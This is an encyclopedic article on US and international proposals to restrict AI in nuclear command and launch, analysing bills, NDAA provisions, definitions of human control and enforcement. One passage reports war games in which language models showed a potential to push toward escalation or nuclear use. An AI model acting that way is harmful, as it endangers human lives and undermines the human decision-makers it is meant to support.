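# Proposals to prohibit or restrict AI in nuclear command and launch

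## Nuclear command systems and the kinds of limit proposed for AI in them

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects a nuclear attack, decides how to respond and sends orders to its nuclear forces. Legislators, diplomats and outside experts have proposed limits on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in NC3. Nearly all the proposals start from the principle that a human should decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. They differ on how much of the work before and after that decision a limit should cover, and on its legal form, which ranges from a government's own policy to a treaty.

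The American nuclear command network is the best documented. By one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), it comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of US nuclear policy, lists five functions for it: detecting and characterizing an attack, planning, bringing decision-makers into conference, receiving and executing the president's orders, and managing the forces (Atlantic Council, *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, 2024). Most of the systems also serve conventional forces (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, 2025). This complicates any limit on AI in "nuclear" systems, since the same satellite or data link may carry both nuclear and conventional traffic. China has a simpler network with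 less old hardware. In India and Pakistan, councils under the prime minister hold the authority that belongs to the president alone in the United States.

### From detection to launch

Every stage of the US launch sequence already uses software, though some stages use more than others. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, reconstructs the sequence from official documents and interviews with former senior officials. In an incoming attack, the sequence begins when infrared sensors on satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines, almost as soon as they ignite. The data pass automatically through ground stations to three command centers: NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defense command in Colorado; US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Omaha, which is responsible for the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center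 at the Pentagon.

Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM then tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way. The assessment system draws on two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). A fault in one type of sensor should therefore not appear in the other. However, the radars may need about ten minutes from launch to detect a missile, and a president might act before then. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to merge sensor data faster, distinguish warheads from decoys and reduce false alarms. AI could also remove the safeguard of independent sources, because a single error could corrupt both the infrared and radar data if one model merged them before any officer saw them separately.

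In the next stage, advice, officers open an emergency conference on a secure line and bring in increasingly senior people. If the warning holds up, the president eventually joins. When they begin discussing strike options, the call becomes a formal decision conference. The options come from the "black book", a set of plans that military planners wrote and lawyers reviewed in advance. STRATCOM keeps revising these plans as targets appear and disappear. Planners can also write a new option during a crisis, but only a small one, because planning and legal review take time. AI has the most to offer at the advice stage, and perhaps the most influence. It could summarize the situation, generate and rank courses of action, and reorder targets as new intelligence arrives. These uses are all decision support, meaning that the software informs a human choice without making it.

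The US president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service explains that the president does not need the agreement of military leaders or Congress, and that neither can overrule the order. A missile from Russian territory could arrive in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the US coast in around 15. Some analysts estimate that this leaves the president less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide.

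The president authenticates the order by reading out a code from a card that officials call the "biscuit". The code proves the president's identity but does not launch anything. A learned model would add little to this step because an exact comparison of two codes always gives the right answer.

The command center then converts the order into an Emergency Action Message, reportedly about 150 characters long, containing the chosen plan, the launch time, and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. Transmission can take as little as a minute. Saltini and colleagues think AI could also help here by routing messages through whatever links survive an attack, faster than any human operator could. Such a tool would not affect the content of the order, but it would operate during launch execution, a stage from which many proposals would exclude AI entirely.

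Human crews still have to carry out a launch order. They first check it against sealed cards kept in a safe. On a submarine, four people reportedly have to take part, and the missiles are ready about 15 minutes after the order arrives. On land, five two-officer crews together control a squadron of 50 missiles. They enter the number of the plan, the computers aim the missiles, and the officers turn their keys at the set time. Two crews are enough to launch, so the launch would go ahead even if the other six officers refused. Land-based missiles can launch within two minutes of the order and cannot be recalled.

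### Fixed rules, learned models and language models

Much of the automation in this sequence is not what most people now call AI. In a fixed-rule system, engineers specify the conditions for each response, such as raising an alert when a heat source reaches a set brightness and moves in a certain way. The same input always gives the same output, and a reviewer can read the rule and test it. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, place missile early warning in this category and add that security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they can predict and verify.

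In machine learning, an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples, without anyone writing the rules. The resulting model can detect patterns too intricate for anyone to specify, but it is less reliable in unfamiliar cases. Because there have been few nuclear crises, developers must train on simulations or other substitutes, and they may learn only in a crisis how closely these resemble the real event. They also can't always explain why a model produced a given output.

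General-purpose language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, also use machine learning, but a single model can summarize intelligence, draft options, answer a commander's questions and operate other software. A tester can run a missile-tracking program against a long list of trajectories, but there is no comparable list of everything a staff officer might ask a language model. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies and war games in which language models showed a potential to contribute to escalation or nuclear use. These results come from exercises and do not give an error rate for a system in service.

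The scope of a limit on "AI" therefore depends on which of these the word covers, and specialists disagree. Mennesson and Harjani, analysts at the Singapore think tank RSIS, reserve the term in NC3 for systems that developers train on large datasets, and exclude pre-programmed rules. A ban using their definition would not prohibit a device that fired missiles whenever a fixed set of sensor readings occurred, with no person involved. Mishra and Reiner count rule-based and expert systems as a narrow form of AI, so a ban using their definition could cover warning software that has been in service for decades. In the best-known near miss, in 1983, the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko warning system, which used no machine learning, falsely reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false.

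### Human in the loop and meaningful human control

Many proposals avoid the problem of defining AI by specifying what a person must do. The most common requirement is a "human in the loop", which means that a specified action cannot happen unless a person takes a positive step. A human "on the loop" has less control, because the machine proceeds by itself and the person can intervene. "Meaningful human control" is a more demanding and more contested standard, under which the person in charge must be able to understand, judge and stop what the system does. Su and colleagues found that governments attach different meanings to all of these terms and have yet to define which actions must stay under human oversight.

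Missile crews meet the standard of having a human in the loop at the moment of release, because each officer has to turn a key. But Knight-Boyle notes that the crews have effectively no context for the order and no basis for judging whether it is lawful. The system relies on people higher up for that judgment.

A president could end up in a similar position. Someone with a few minutes to decide may accept a machine's confident assessment without weighing it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A human would still formally make the decision, but would be relying on the machine's judgment. The exact wording of the US commitment therefore matters. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop wherever an action is "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing"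 extends the promise to warning and advice, although "critical" leaves officials room to decide how far back it reaches.

### What is publicly known about current use

US commanders have become more open about AI. Mishra and Reiner observe that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI directly. According to The Washington Times (2024), General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told reporters in August 2024 that US strategic forces prohibit AI from authorizing nuclear operations, and that its value lay in analyzing surveillance and intelligence data. That October, in his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, Cotton said that the command was developing "human-led decision support tools" that include AI, and that AI must never make the decisions. He also called for research on the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear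 decision-making processes".

In March 2025 Cotton repeated the "in the loop" pledge to Congress in the 2022 wording. A year later the new commander described AI and machine learning as "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". Daryl Kimball, who directs a Washington advocacy group, quoted that statement in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (July 2026). He warned that the speed AI makes possible may endanger human oversight of nuclear plans as well as of the final decision. The commander's statement, which concerns the interpretation of large data streams, confirms that the command uses AI but does not place that use at any particular point between warning and launch.

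There is little evidence about specific tools. NORAD's Pathfinder program merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, previously kept in separate systems. OpenAI has agreed to let cleared researchers at three US nuclear weapons laboratories test its reasoning models, and Anthropic has worked with the agency that oversees those laboratories to evaluate one of its models. Saltini and colleagues infer from these arrangements and from official statements that cutting-edge AI is very probably already being integrated into NC3. They may be right, but laboratory trials are weak evidence of what is happening in command posts. A better reason to expect integration is that the Pentagon is replacing much of the old network anyway, at a cost that the Congressional Budget Office put at $154 billion for 2025 to 2034.

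Outsiders have even less information about other countries because, according to the European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making* (2025), most information about NC3 is secret. China is thought to be fielding a layered network of warning satellites and radars, but Su and colleagues found no evidence directly linking AI to it. Their evidence on Russia comes from Western studies of Russian experts, who broadly favor keeping people in charge of nuclear use. According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2025), just over half of the nuclear-armed states have explicitly said they intend to keep human control over decisions on nuclear use.

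AI can also affect a nuclear decision from outside NC3, in weapons that a rule covering only NC3 would not restrict. During the May 2025 conflict, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which use AI for guidance and target recognition, at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centers. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues see the episode as a strong incentive for Pakistan to automate more of its own response.

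### The instruments, in order of legal force

Seven kinds of instrument, three domestic and four international, could limit any of these uses. They are ranked by legal force within each group.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral policy | Officials of the government that adopts it | Superiors can discipline the official; the government can also change the policy |
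| Statement of policy in a statute | Usually nobody, in the sense of an enforceable duty | Legislators can object, hold hearings or pass a stricter law |
| Statutory prohibition, often on funding | The executive branch of one state | The act is unlawful, and officials risk discipline or, in some cases, prosecution |
| Political declaration | Governments that endorse it, politically only | Criticism and loss of trust |
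| UN General Assembly resolution | No state legally; it is a recommendation to UN members | Criticism and further resolutions |
| Moratorium | States that declare it, usually politically only | Other states may resume the activity |
| Treaty | States that ratify it, under international law | Other parties can use any inspection or dispute procedure, suspend their own obligations or withdraw |

The American "human in the loop" pledge began as unilateral policy, and a later administration could replace it on its own. Congress went one step further in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, which includes a statement of policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". A funding prohibition would be a stronger limit, because officials cannot lawfully spend money that Congress has forbidden them to spend. But it would not bind other countries, and a president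 might argue that it intrudes on the powers of the commander in chief, from which the authority to launch derives.

The international instruments reach further but, except for treaties, have little legal force. In 2024, states including France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" on military AI, which included a clause on human control over nuclear decisions. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle that November. The General Assembly's resolution of December 2025 on AI in NC3 passed with 118 votes, none of them from a nuclear-armed state. A moratorium is a stronger commitment than a resolution because the state itself makes it, as the Soviet Union and the United States did when they stopped nuclear test explosions in the early 1990s, but the state can usually end it by announcement. Treaties can also lapse, as New START, the last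 treaty to cap the US and Russian arsenals, did in early 2026.

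## US bills and defense laws from 2023 to 2025

In April 2023 a few legislators from both parties introduced a bill to prohibit federal funding for autonomous nuclear launches. It would have put into law a rule like the human-in-the-loop pledge in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The bill never got out of committee, although some websites report that Congress passed it. Its sponsors then offered shorter versions as amendments to the annual defense bills, and in December 2024 Congress enacted a single sentence of policy on the subject.

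### The commission's recommendation and the 2022 pledge

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2019, made an early call for a public rule. In 2021 it recommended that the United States confirm in public that, under its existing policy, "only human beings can authorize" the use of nuclear weapons. It also wanted the government to ask China and Russia to promise the same. The recommendation did not mention a statute.

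The 2022 review made the announcement in broader terms than the commission's. The commission's wording covers only the authorization of nuclear use, while the review's includes "informing" decisions, which extends to some warning and advice. The review also covers decisions to end nuclear use, which would have to be sent over the same damaged network as decisions to begin it. A pledge this broad constrains an administration little while it remains policy, because the officials who made it also decide what it means.

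### How the 2023 bill would have worked

Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Ken Buck, a Republican, introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* in the House on April 26, 2023. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the Senate version with Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders. The two texts differ only in minor wording.

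Most of the bill is argument, starting with nine findings. They include the commission's recommendation, the 2022 sentence and a State Department declaration of February 2023 that repeats much of that sentence. The humanitarian findings cite commanders' duty to reduce harm to civilians, a report by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic on robots' lack of compassion, and the millions of deaths, firestorms and crop failures that would follow a large nuclear war. One finding is shaky because it cites a ban on indiscriminate weapons in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons but quotes words about the "placement" of weapons that come from the treaty's rules on mines and booby traps. After the findings comes a "sense of Congress", a formal expression of opinion, that artificial intelligence should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Neither the findings nor this statement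 would have been legally binding, though a government lawyer might have used them to interpret the rest of the bill.

Section 4, the binding part, would have barred officials from committing or spending federal money to use an autonomous weapons system without meaningful human control, either to launch a nuclear weapon or to "select or engage targets" for a launch. The bar would have applied to every fiscal year, so Congress would not have needed to renew it.

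The bill uses the definition of "autonomous weapons system" in Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which covers systems that can choose and attack targets by themselves after someone has switched them on. It fixes that definition as of the day of enactment, so the Pentagon could not have narrowed the ban later by rewriting the directive. Section 4, including the definition, does not mention artificial intelligence. The ban would therefore have covered both a device that fired on fixed sensor rules and one that relied on a learned model, and applying it would not have required settling the dispute over what counts as AI.

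The bill uses a less demanding definition of "meaningful human control" than much of the debate does. It defines the term as human control of "the selection and engagement of targets" and of "the time, location, and manner of use". The definition does not require the person to have good information, enough time or any understanding of how the software reached its output. A president who took four minutes to pick a model's top-ranked option would still have controlled the target and the timing. The definition also leaves open whether a human "on the loop", who can veto a machine's choice, has control.

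The two definitions seem to overlap, because a machine that selects and engages targets with no further human input would seem to lack human control of selection and engagement. The phrase "not subject to meaningful human control" therefore adds something only if a person can exercise enough control in advance, by fixing the targets and conditions before switching the system on. That reading would help a government that wanted an automatic retaliation system. If a president approved the targets and trigger conditions during a crisis and then armed the system, government lawyers could argue that the president had controlled every element on the list. The opposing argument is that the trigger, not a person, would set the time, and the bill does not settle which argument is right.

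The clause on target selection also applies before a launch, to the planning that Strategic Command does continuously. But it covers only targeting by an autonomous weapons system, so it probably would not have covered software that proposed targets for officers to approve.

A larger gap is that the operative text of section 4 forbids spending money "to use" such a system, while the heading refers to money to "deploy" nuclear weapons with one. Research, testing and purchase would all have stayed lawful. The ban would have applied only when someone used the system to pick targets or to launch, by which point a spending rule has very little force.

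The bill was legally stronger than the 2022 sentence but narrower in scope. It would have added permanence, a definition and legal consequences for officials. It also named target selection, but it dropped nearly everything that the word "informing" covers and did not deal with ending nuclear use.

The House bill eventually had 21 Democratic and 5 Republican sponsors but got no further than referral to the Armed Services and Foreign Affairs committees, according to LegiScan, a legislative tracking service. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker records one action on the Senate bill, its introduction on May 1, 2023. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, marks the act as defunct. Members introduced new bills on AI and nuclear weapons in 2026.

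### Whether a law adds anything to the policy

An obvious objection to the bill is that policy already forbade what it prohibited. When Lieu offered a version of it that summer, Fox News reported that senior military leaders said they were already following the idea. The officials it cited were AI advisers at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East and does not control the nuclear forces, so their statements are weak evidence about nuclear practice. Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies raised a different doubt, telling the Daily Dot that the risk of an AI-launched weapon was "generally overplayed" (Thalen, *Lawmakers introduce legislation to prevent AI from launching a nuke*). The author Nina Schick called the bill an important step, but wanted legislators to think less about robots escaping control and more about the generative AI already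 reaching hundreds of millions of people.

The sponsors presented the bill as a way to codify existing policy, MeriTalk, a trade outlet on government technology, reported at the time. Buck accepted that military AI could serve national security, but he said in Government Executive's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Keep AI from Going Nuclear* that using it to launch nuclear weapons without a human chain of command was "reckless, dangerous, and should be prohibited".

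The argument for codifying the pledge is that policy can change without Congress. A new administration can issue a new posture review, and a defense secretary can sign a new directive, whereas repealing a statute takes both houses and normally the president's signature. The argument is fair, since the posture review containing the pledge was only about six months old when the sponsors introduced their bill, and the previous review, in 2018, had no similar pledge.

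The objection still partly holds. The bill would have written into law human authority over the launch, which no American official was proposing to give up, but left most uses of AI in warning and advice to the Pentagon's discretion. Commanders say they want AI at those stages. A skeptic could reasonably support the bill as a precaution with little downside and still expect it to change nothing about the systems under development.

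Stewart saw a different benefit, that a considered American approach might persuade adversaries to adopt similar policies. This fits the commission's advice to seek commitments from Russia and China, and a limit is more credible if a president cannot drop it overnight. However, a law that banned using a system but not building it would give foreign governments very little to observe.

### Amendments to the defense bills for fiscal 2024

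The NDAA is one of the few bills that Congress treats as "must-pass" every year (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). Legislators with a narrow proposal and no prospect of a separate vote therefore try to attach it to the NDAA, as Lieu did within two months.

His first *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10* (2023), filed in June, would have required the secretary of defense to ensure that launching any nuclear weapon took "meaningful human control", rather than ban spending as the bill did. It kept the bill's definition of control but dropped the term "autonomous weapons system", so it would have applied to every launch, whatever the technology. This design was better in one respect, because the duty would have applied in peacetime, while the secretary's staff were writing specifications and procedures, as well as on the day of a launch.

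The revised amendment of July 10 put that duty in a single sentence and dropped the definition. This removed target selection, which only the definition had mentioned, and would have left the secretary to decide what meaningful control was. Two Republicans, Juan Ciscomani and Zachary Nunn, supported the proposal along with several Democrats. Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed a related amendment that would have required the Pentagon to follow the State Department's declaration of February 2023. Lynch's amendment was broader because the declaration covers "informing" nuclear decisions as well as executing them.

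Members filed more than 1,300 amendments that year. The House Rules Committee decides which amendments get a vote. Its July 12 list, in *Providing for Consideration of the Bill (H.R. 2670)* (2023), has none under Lieu's name and one under Lynch's, on suicide prevention. In the Senate, Markey filed more than a dozen amendments, including one based on the 2023 bill, as Musto (2023) reported in *Massachusetts Democrat calls for legislation*.

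Lieu tried again in September with an *Amendment to H.R. 4365, as Reported* (2023), the defense appropriations bill. The amendment would have barred the use of any money in the bill to launch a nuclear weapon "without meaningful human control", a term it did not define. It would have restricted spending directly, but only spending funded by that act. Authorization acts set policy and approve programs, while separate appropriations acts provide the money. When Congress passed the fiscal 2024 NDAA that December, by 310 votes to 118 in the House and 87 to 13 in the Senate, the Pentagon was still running on stopgap funding, as Harris (2023) explained in *Congress passed the FY24 defense policy bill*.

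None of these texts became law. A year later Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group, said that until the fiscal 2025 act there had been "zero laws governing AI use in nuclear weapons systems".

### Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 act

Section 1627 of the House version of the FY2025 NDAA, which passed by 217 votes to 199, declared it US policy to keep a "human in the loop" for critical nuclear weapons decisions. The Senate committee's version had no equivalent, according to a comparison by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The act that President Biden signed in December 2024 addresses the subject in section 1638, in different words. Encode, which took part in the drafting, credited Markey, Lieu and Representative Sara Jacobs as the measure's champions in Congress in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*.

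The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, opens with a sense of Congress that is largely favorable to AI. In it, Congress lists opportunities to secure strategic communications and early warning networks, make planning more efficient and model how weapons function, but urges "particular care" that the new tools do not expose critical strategic assets to compromise. Under the statement of US policy that follows, the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The statement applies this to the working of the weapons themselves, to checks that orders from commanders are genuine, and to the principle that there must be "positive human actions in execution of" a president's decisions on nuclear use.

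The section creates no enforceable duty. It uses the verb "should" and does not assign the task to any official, withhold any money, require a report or set a penalty. It also does not define "safeguards" or "positive human actions". Congress declared that AI should not undermine the existing principle that a person must act before a weapon is released, but did not itself require that action. The Pentagon's own rules contain the details of that principle, and the Pentagon can revise them.

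The wording of section 1638 is also narrower than that of the 2022 pledge. It keeps "execution" but drops "informing", and its first half supports using AI in warning and planning. But the section also covers checking that an order is genuine and the working of the weapons themselves, both of which the 2023 bill left out. Bad software could cause either to fail even if every human in the chain did the right thing.

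Several accounts make the section sound stronger than it is. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* described it as directing that nuclear weapons "must remain under meaningful human control", a phrase the section does not contain. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) described it as requiring positive human action and linked it to the understanding Biden and Xi reached in Lima the month before. Encode called it a turning point, which it was only in the sense that Congress had taken a position for the first time. Members can now hold officials to that position at hearings, Pentagon lawyers can cite it when they review a program, and it has no expiry date.

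### The fiscal 2026 act

The FY2026 NDAA, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, had nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Many were meant to speed up adoption, others required the Pentagon to write standards, and one created an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials to formulate policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that AI has its own subtitle among the act's cyber provisions. Two detailed reviews of the act's nuclear provisions, the Federation of American Scientists' *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* and Liang's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight* (2026), mention no limit on AI in nuclear command.

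Congress has used stronger legal tools on other nuclear issues. Every year since fiscal 2017, it had barred the Air Force from using that year's funds to reduce the number of deployed intercontinental missiles below 400. The fiscal 2026 act moved that minimum into Title 10, the permanent code of military law, where it stays until a later Congress repeals it, and added a minimum of 450 launch facilities. Narrower funding restrictions are also common. The House's fiscal 2025 bill barred money for retiring one type of submarine warhead, and the Senate's would have limited the Air Force secretary's travel budget until a report on loading extra warheads arrived. Congress could have used any of these methods in section 1638 but included only a statement of policy, which suggests that it lacked the votes or the interest to do more.

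### How a funding prohibition binds a president

The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law. Every military activity costs money, if only for salaries and electricity, so a ban on spending for an activity is in effect a ban on the activity. The president does not personally sign contracts or certify payments, so the ban works through the people who do and the lawyers who advise them. Under the Antideficiency Act, officials who commit money that the law has not made available face discipline, and those who do it knowingly and willfully risk a fine or up to two years in prison. Prosecutions are almost unheard of, but few program managers want to risk one. A statutory ban would also give a military officer a legal ground for refusing an order to switch on a forbidden system.

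A funding ban suits the missile minimum very well because retiring missiles takes months, leaves a trail of contracts and changes something that outsiders can count. An autonomous launch would be over in minutes and require almost no extra spending at that moment. A funding ban on AI in nuclear command would therefore have to cover development and purchase, which the 2023 bill did not. The bill might still have discouraged procurement, since Pentagon lawyers would have asked why the department was buying a system that nobody could lawfully use for its purpose.

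Secrecy makes breaches of such a ban harder to detect. Much of the spending on nuclear command is classified, so only members of Congress and staff with access could notice a breach, and they would have to know which program to ask about. The 2023 bill did not require any official to certify compliance. The Iran-Contra affair shows how White House staff can get around a funding ban. In the mid-1980s Congress barred defense and intelligence agencies from funding the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but National Security Council staff kept the rebels supplied with foreign donations, private gifts and the proceeds of secret arms sales to Iran. The scheme became public only in late 1986. An automated launch system would be harder to fund secretly than a guerrilla force because it would have to connect to the real network, but hiding a new function in a lawful software upgrade would take no extra money.

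A president might also claim the ban intrudes on his powers as commander in chief. In 2014 the Obama administration exchanged five Taliban prisoners at Guantánamo Bay for a captured American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required before spending money on such a transfer. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, found that the Pentagon had violated both the funding restriction and the Antideficiency Act. The administration answered that waiting would have endangered the soldier and interfered with the president's constitutional duties, and nobody faced charges.

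The strength of that claim would depend on what the ban covers. Legislators have also proposed using funding bans to restrict presidents themselves. The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2023, which The Lobby News summarizes, would bar money for a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. A milder amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) would have required the speaker of the House to validate the president's decision to strike first. Neither proposal became law. Both would limit when a president may fight, which is central to the commander's role. The AI bill would have left the president free to order a launch at any time, as long as humans controlled it. That looks much more like a rule about military equipment and procedure, which the Constitution lets Congress make. The claim would be most persuasive if a president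 believed that a surprise attack might kill the whole chain of command and wanted a machine to guarantee retaliation.

Courts would probably not settle the matter. In *Holtzman v. Schlesinger* (1973), a federal appeals court declined to rule on the bombing of Cambodia because it considered the issue a political question. In *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000), another upheld the dismissal of a suit that members of Congress had brought over the air war in Yugoslavia, because they lacked standing. Someone challenging an AI launch system would have to show a personal injury from a classified program that had not yet done anything, and the government could invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence. In practice, enforcement would fall to the Pentagon's own lawyers and budget officers and to the congressional committees that decide each year whether to keep paying for the program.

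## The 2026 US bills and the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027

Congress came closer to a binding limit in 2026 than in any of the three previous years. Between March and June, several senators introduced bills to restrict the Pentagon's use of AI, and two of the bills would prohibit some uses in nuclear launches outright. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee included its own prohibition in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. The committee's prohibition would be the first binding rule on the subject in a US statute if enacted, but Congress had not agreed on a final bill by early December.

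### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The immediate cause of the bills was a dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic over how the Pentagon could use the company's Claude models. The dispute had little to do with nuclear weapons. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to allow every lawful use, and Anthropic would not give up the two restrictions. At the end of February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

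Pentagon officials said they had no interest in doing either of the things Anthropic had ruled out. They objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations its software could support. Their argument drew attention to how few legal limits existed. No statute prohibited fully autonomous weapons, and the only provision on AI in nuclear command was the 2024 statement of policy, which creates no enforceable duty.

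The main rules on autonomous weapons were in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the directive, senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Commanders and operators must also be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

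### Slotkin's bill

Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (S. 4113) on March 17, less than three weeks after Trump's order. It opens with a sense of Congress that the United States must "aggressively adopt" AI in its armed forces, then bars the Department of Defense from three uses of it. Two of these, surveillance of people in the United States without an individual legal basis and lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment, are largely the same uses that Anthropic restricts. The third is using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon".

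The secretary of defense could waive the rule on autonomous weapons but not the one on nuclear launch. A waiver would cover one system for up to a year, and the secretary could renew it. The secretary would have to certify personally that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver, and that the system was no more likely than trained human operators to produce a result the commander did not intend. Congress would have to be notified within five days.

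There are good reasons to keep nuclear weapons out of this procedure. The certification compares a machine's error rate with the "documented error rate" of people doing the same job, and no such record exists for nuclear launch decisions. A waiver for extraordinary circumstances would also be available in the kind of crisis when an automated launch system would be most dangerous.

However, Slotkin's bill provides no way to check compliance with the nuclear rule. All its reporting duties arise from waivers, so Congress would never receive a report about the one rule that the secretary cannot waive. The bill also does not require nuclear-related tests or records, or make any official responsible for compliance. Because it does not prohibit funding, a breach would not automatically trigger the Antideficiency Act and its penalties.

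Another problem is the word "execution," which in nuclear command usually refers to the steps after the president's decision. The ban would cover a machine that launched weapons by itself, because it would also be executing the launch, but probably would not cover software that advised a president to launch.

### Gillibrand's bill and its overlapping sections

Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the longer and stricter *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) on June 2. Section 6 would bar the department from using AI "for the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon", or to execute a launch or detonation. The launch ban would not change any known US practice, but the targeting ban could affect everyday work at Strategic Command, where planners keep revising their target lists.

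Section 3 would require approval for "high-consequence" uses of AI. Before anyone could deploy such AI in operations, an official no lower than an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to find in writing that it met eight requirements, including realistic testing, legal review, clear procedures for operators to override it, and logs that investigators could use later. The section also lists categories that must go through this process, starting with AI that selects targets for a nuclear weapon or executes its launch, even though section 6 forbids both uses.

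The best reading is that the flat prohibition in section 6 prevails, because section 3 sets conditions for approval but does not authorize anything. An official who tried to approve an AI launch system would also need a legal review, and the reviewing lawyer would find the prohibition in the same act.

A government lawyer could argue that section 6 bans something narrower than all AI in nuclear targeting, such as AI that picks targets without human review. Courts try to avoid readings that leave part of a statute with no effect, and a total ban would leave the nuclear entry in section 3 without any. Under the narrower reading, a tool that proposes targets to officers could be approved under section 3. Section 4 would support this argument because it declares that AI may support analysis and recommendations as long as it does not replace accountable human judgment.

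The overlap seems to have come about because the drafters listed every use that section 6 restricts. The list also includes the other two restricted uses, autonomous weapons and the analysis of people in the United States. Some of those systems would still need approval, because the restrictions on them have exceptions and section 8 lets the secretary ask Congress to authorize a particular autonomous weapon by joint resolution. Section 8 offers no such route for nuclear weapons, so there was nothing left to approve. The drafters could fix this with a sentence saying that section 3 does not authorize anything section 6 prohibits.

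The list also does not name AI in early warning or nuclear communications, which Gillibrand's bill would generally allow and whose failure could do great harm. The bill's definitions do mention "any use relating to nuclear command, control, and communications" as an example of a high-consequence application. But the definition covers applications that the secretary designates, and it is unclear whether the example requires the secretary to designate these uses.

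### The Coons-Reed bill and section 1647

The text that reached the defense bill came mainly from two senior Democrats. Jack Reed of Rhode Island is the ranking member of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Chris Coons of Delaware holds the same position on the subcommittee that writes the defense budget. They introduced their bill on June 8. The Armed Services Committee finished its draft NDAA on June 10, and its Republican majority accepted language that largely follows the Reed-Coons bill, the Arms Control Association reports. The draft also takes substantial portions from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Two days is little time to consider a new regulatory system, so the two sides had probably negotiated the language in advance.

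Section 1647 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would add a new section 4577 to Title 10. Under subsection (e), "except as may be provided in another statute", the secretary of defense "may not use autonomy or an artificial intelligence capability" for certain purposes, the first of which is "the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The subsection would also restrict domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons.

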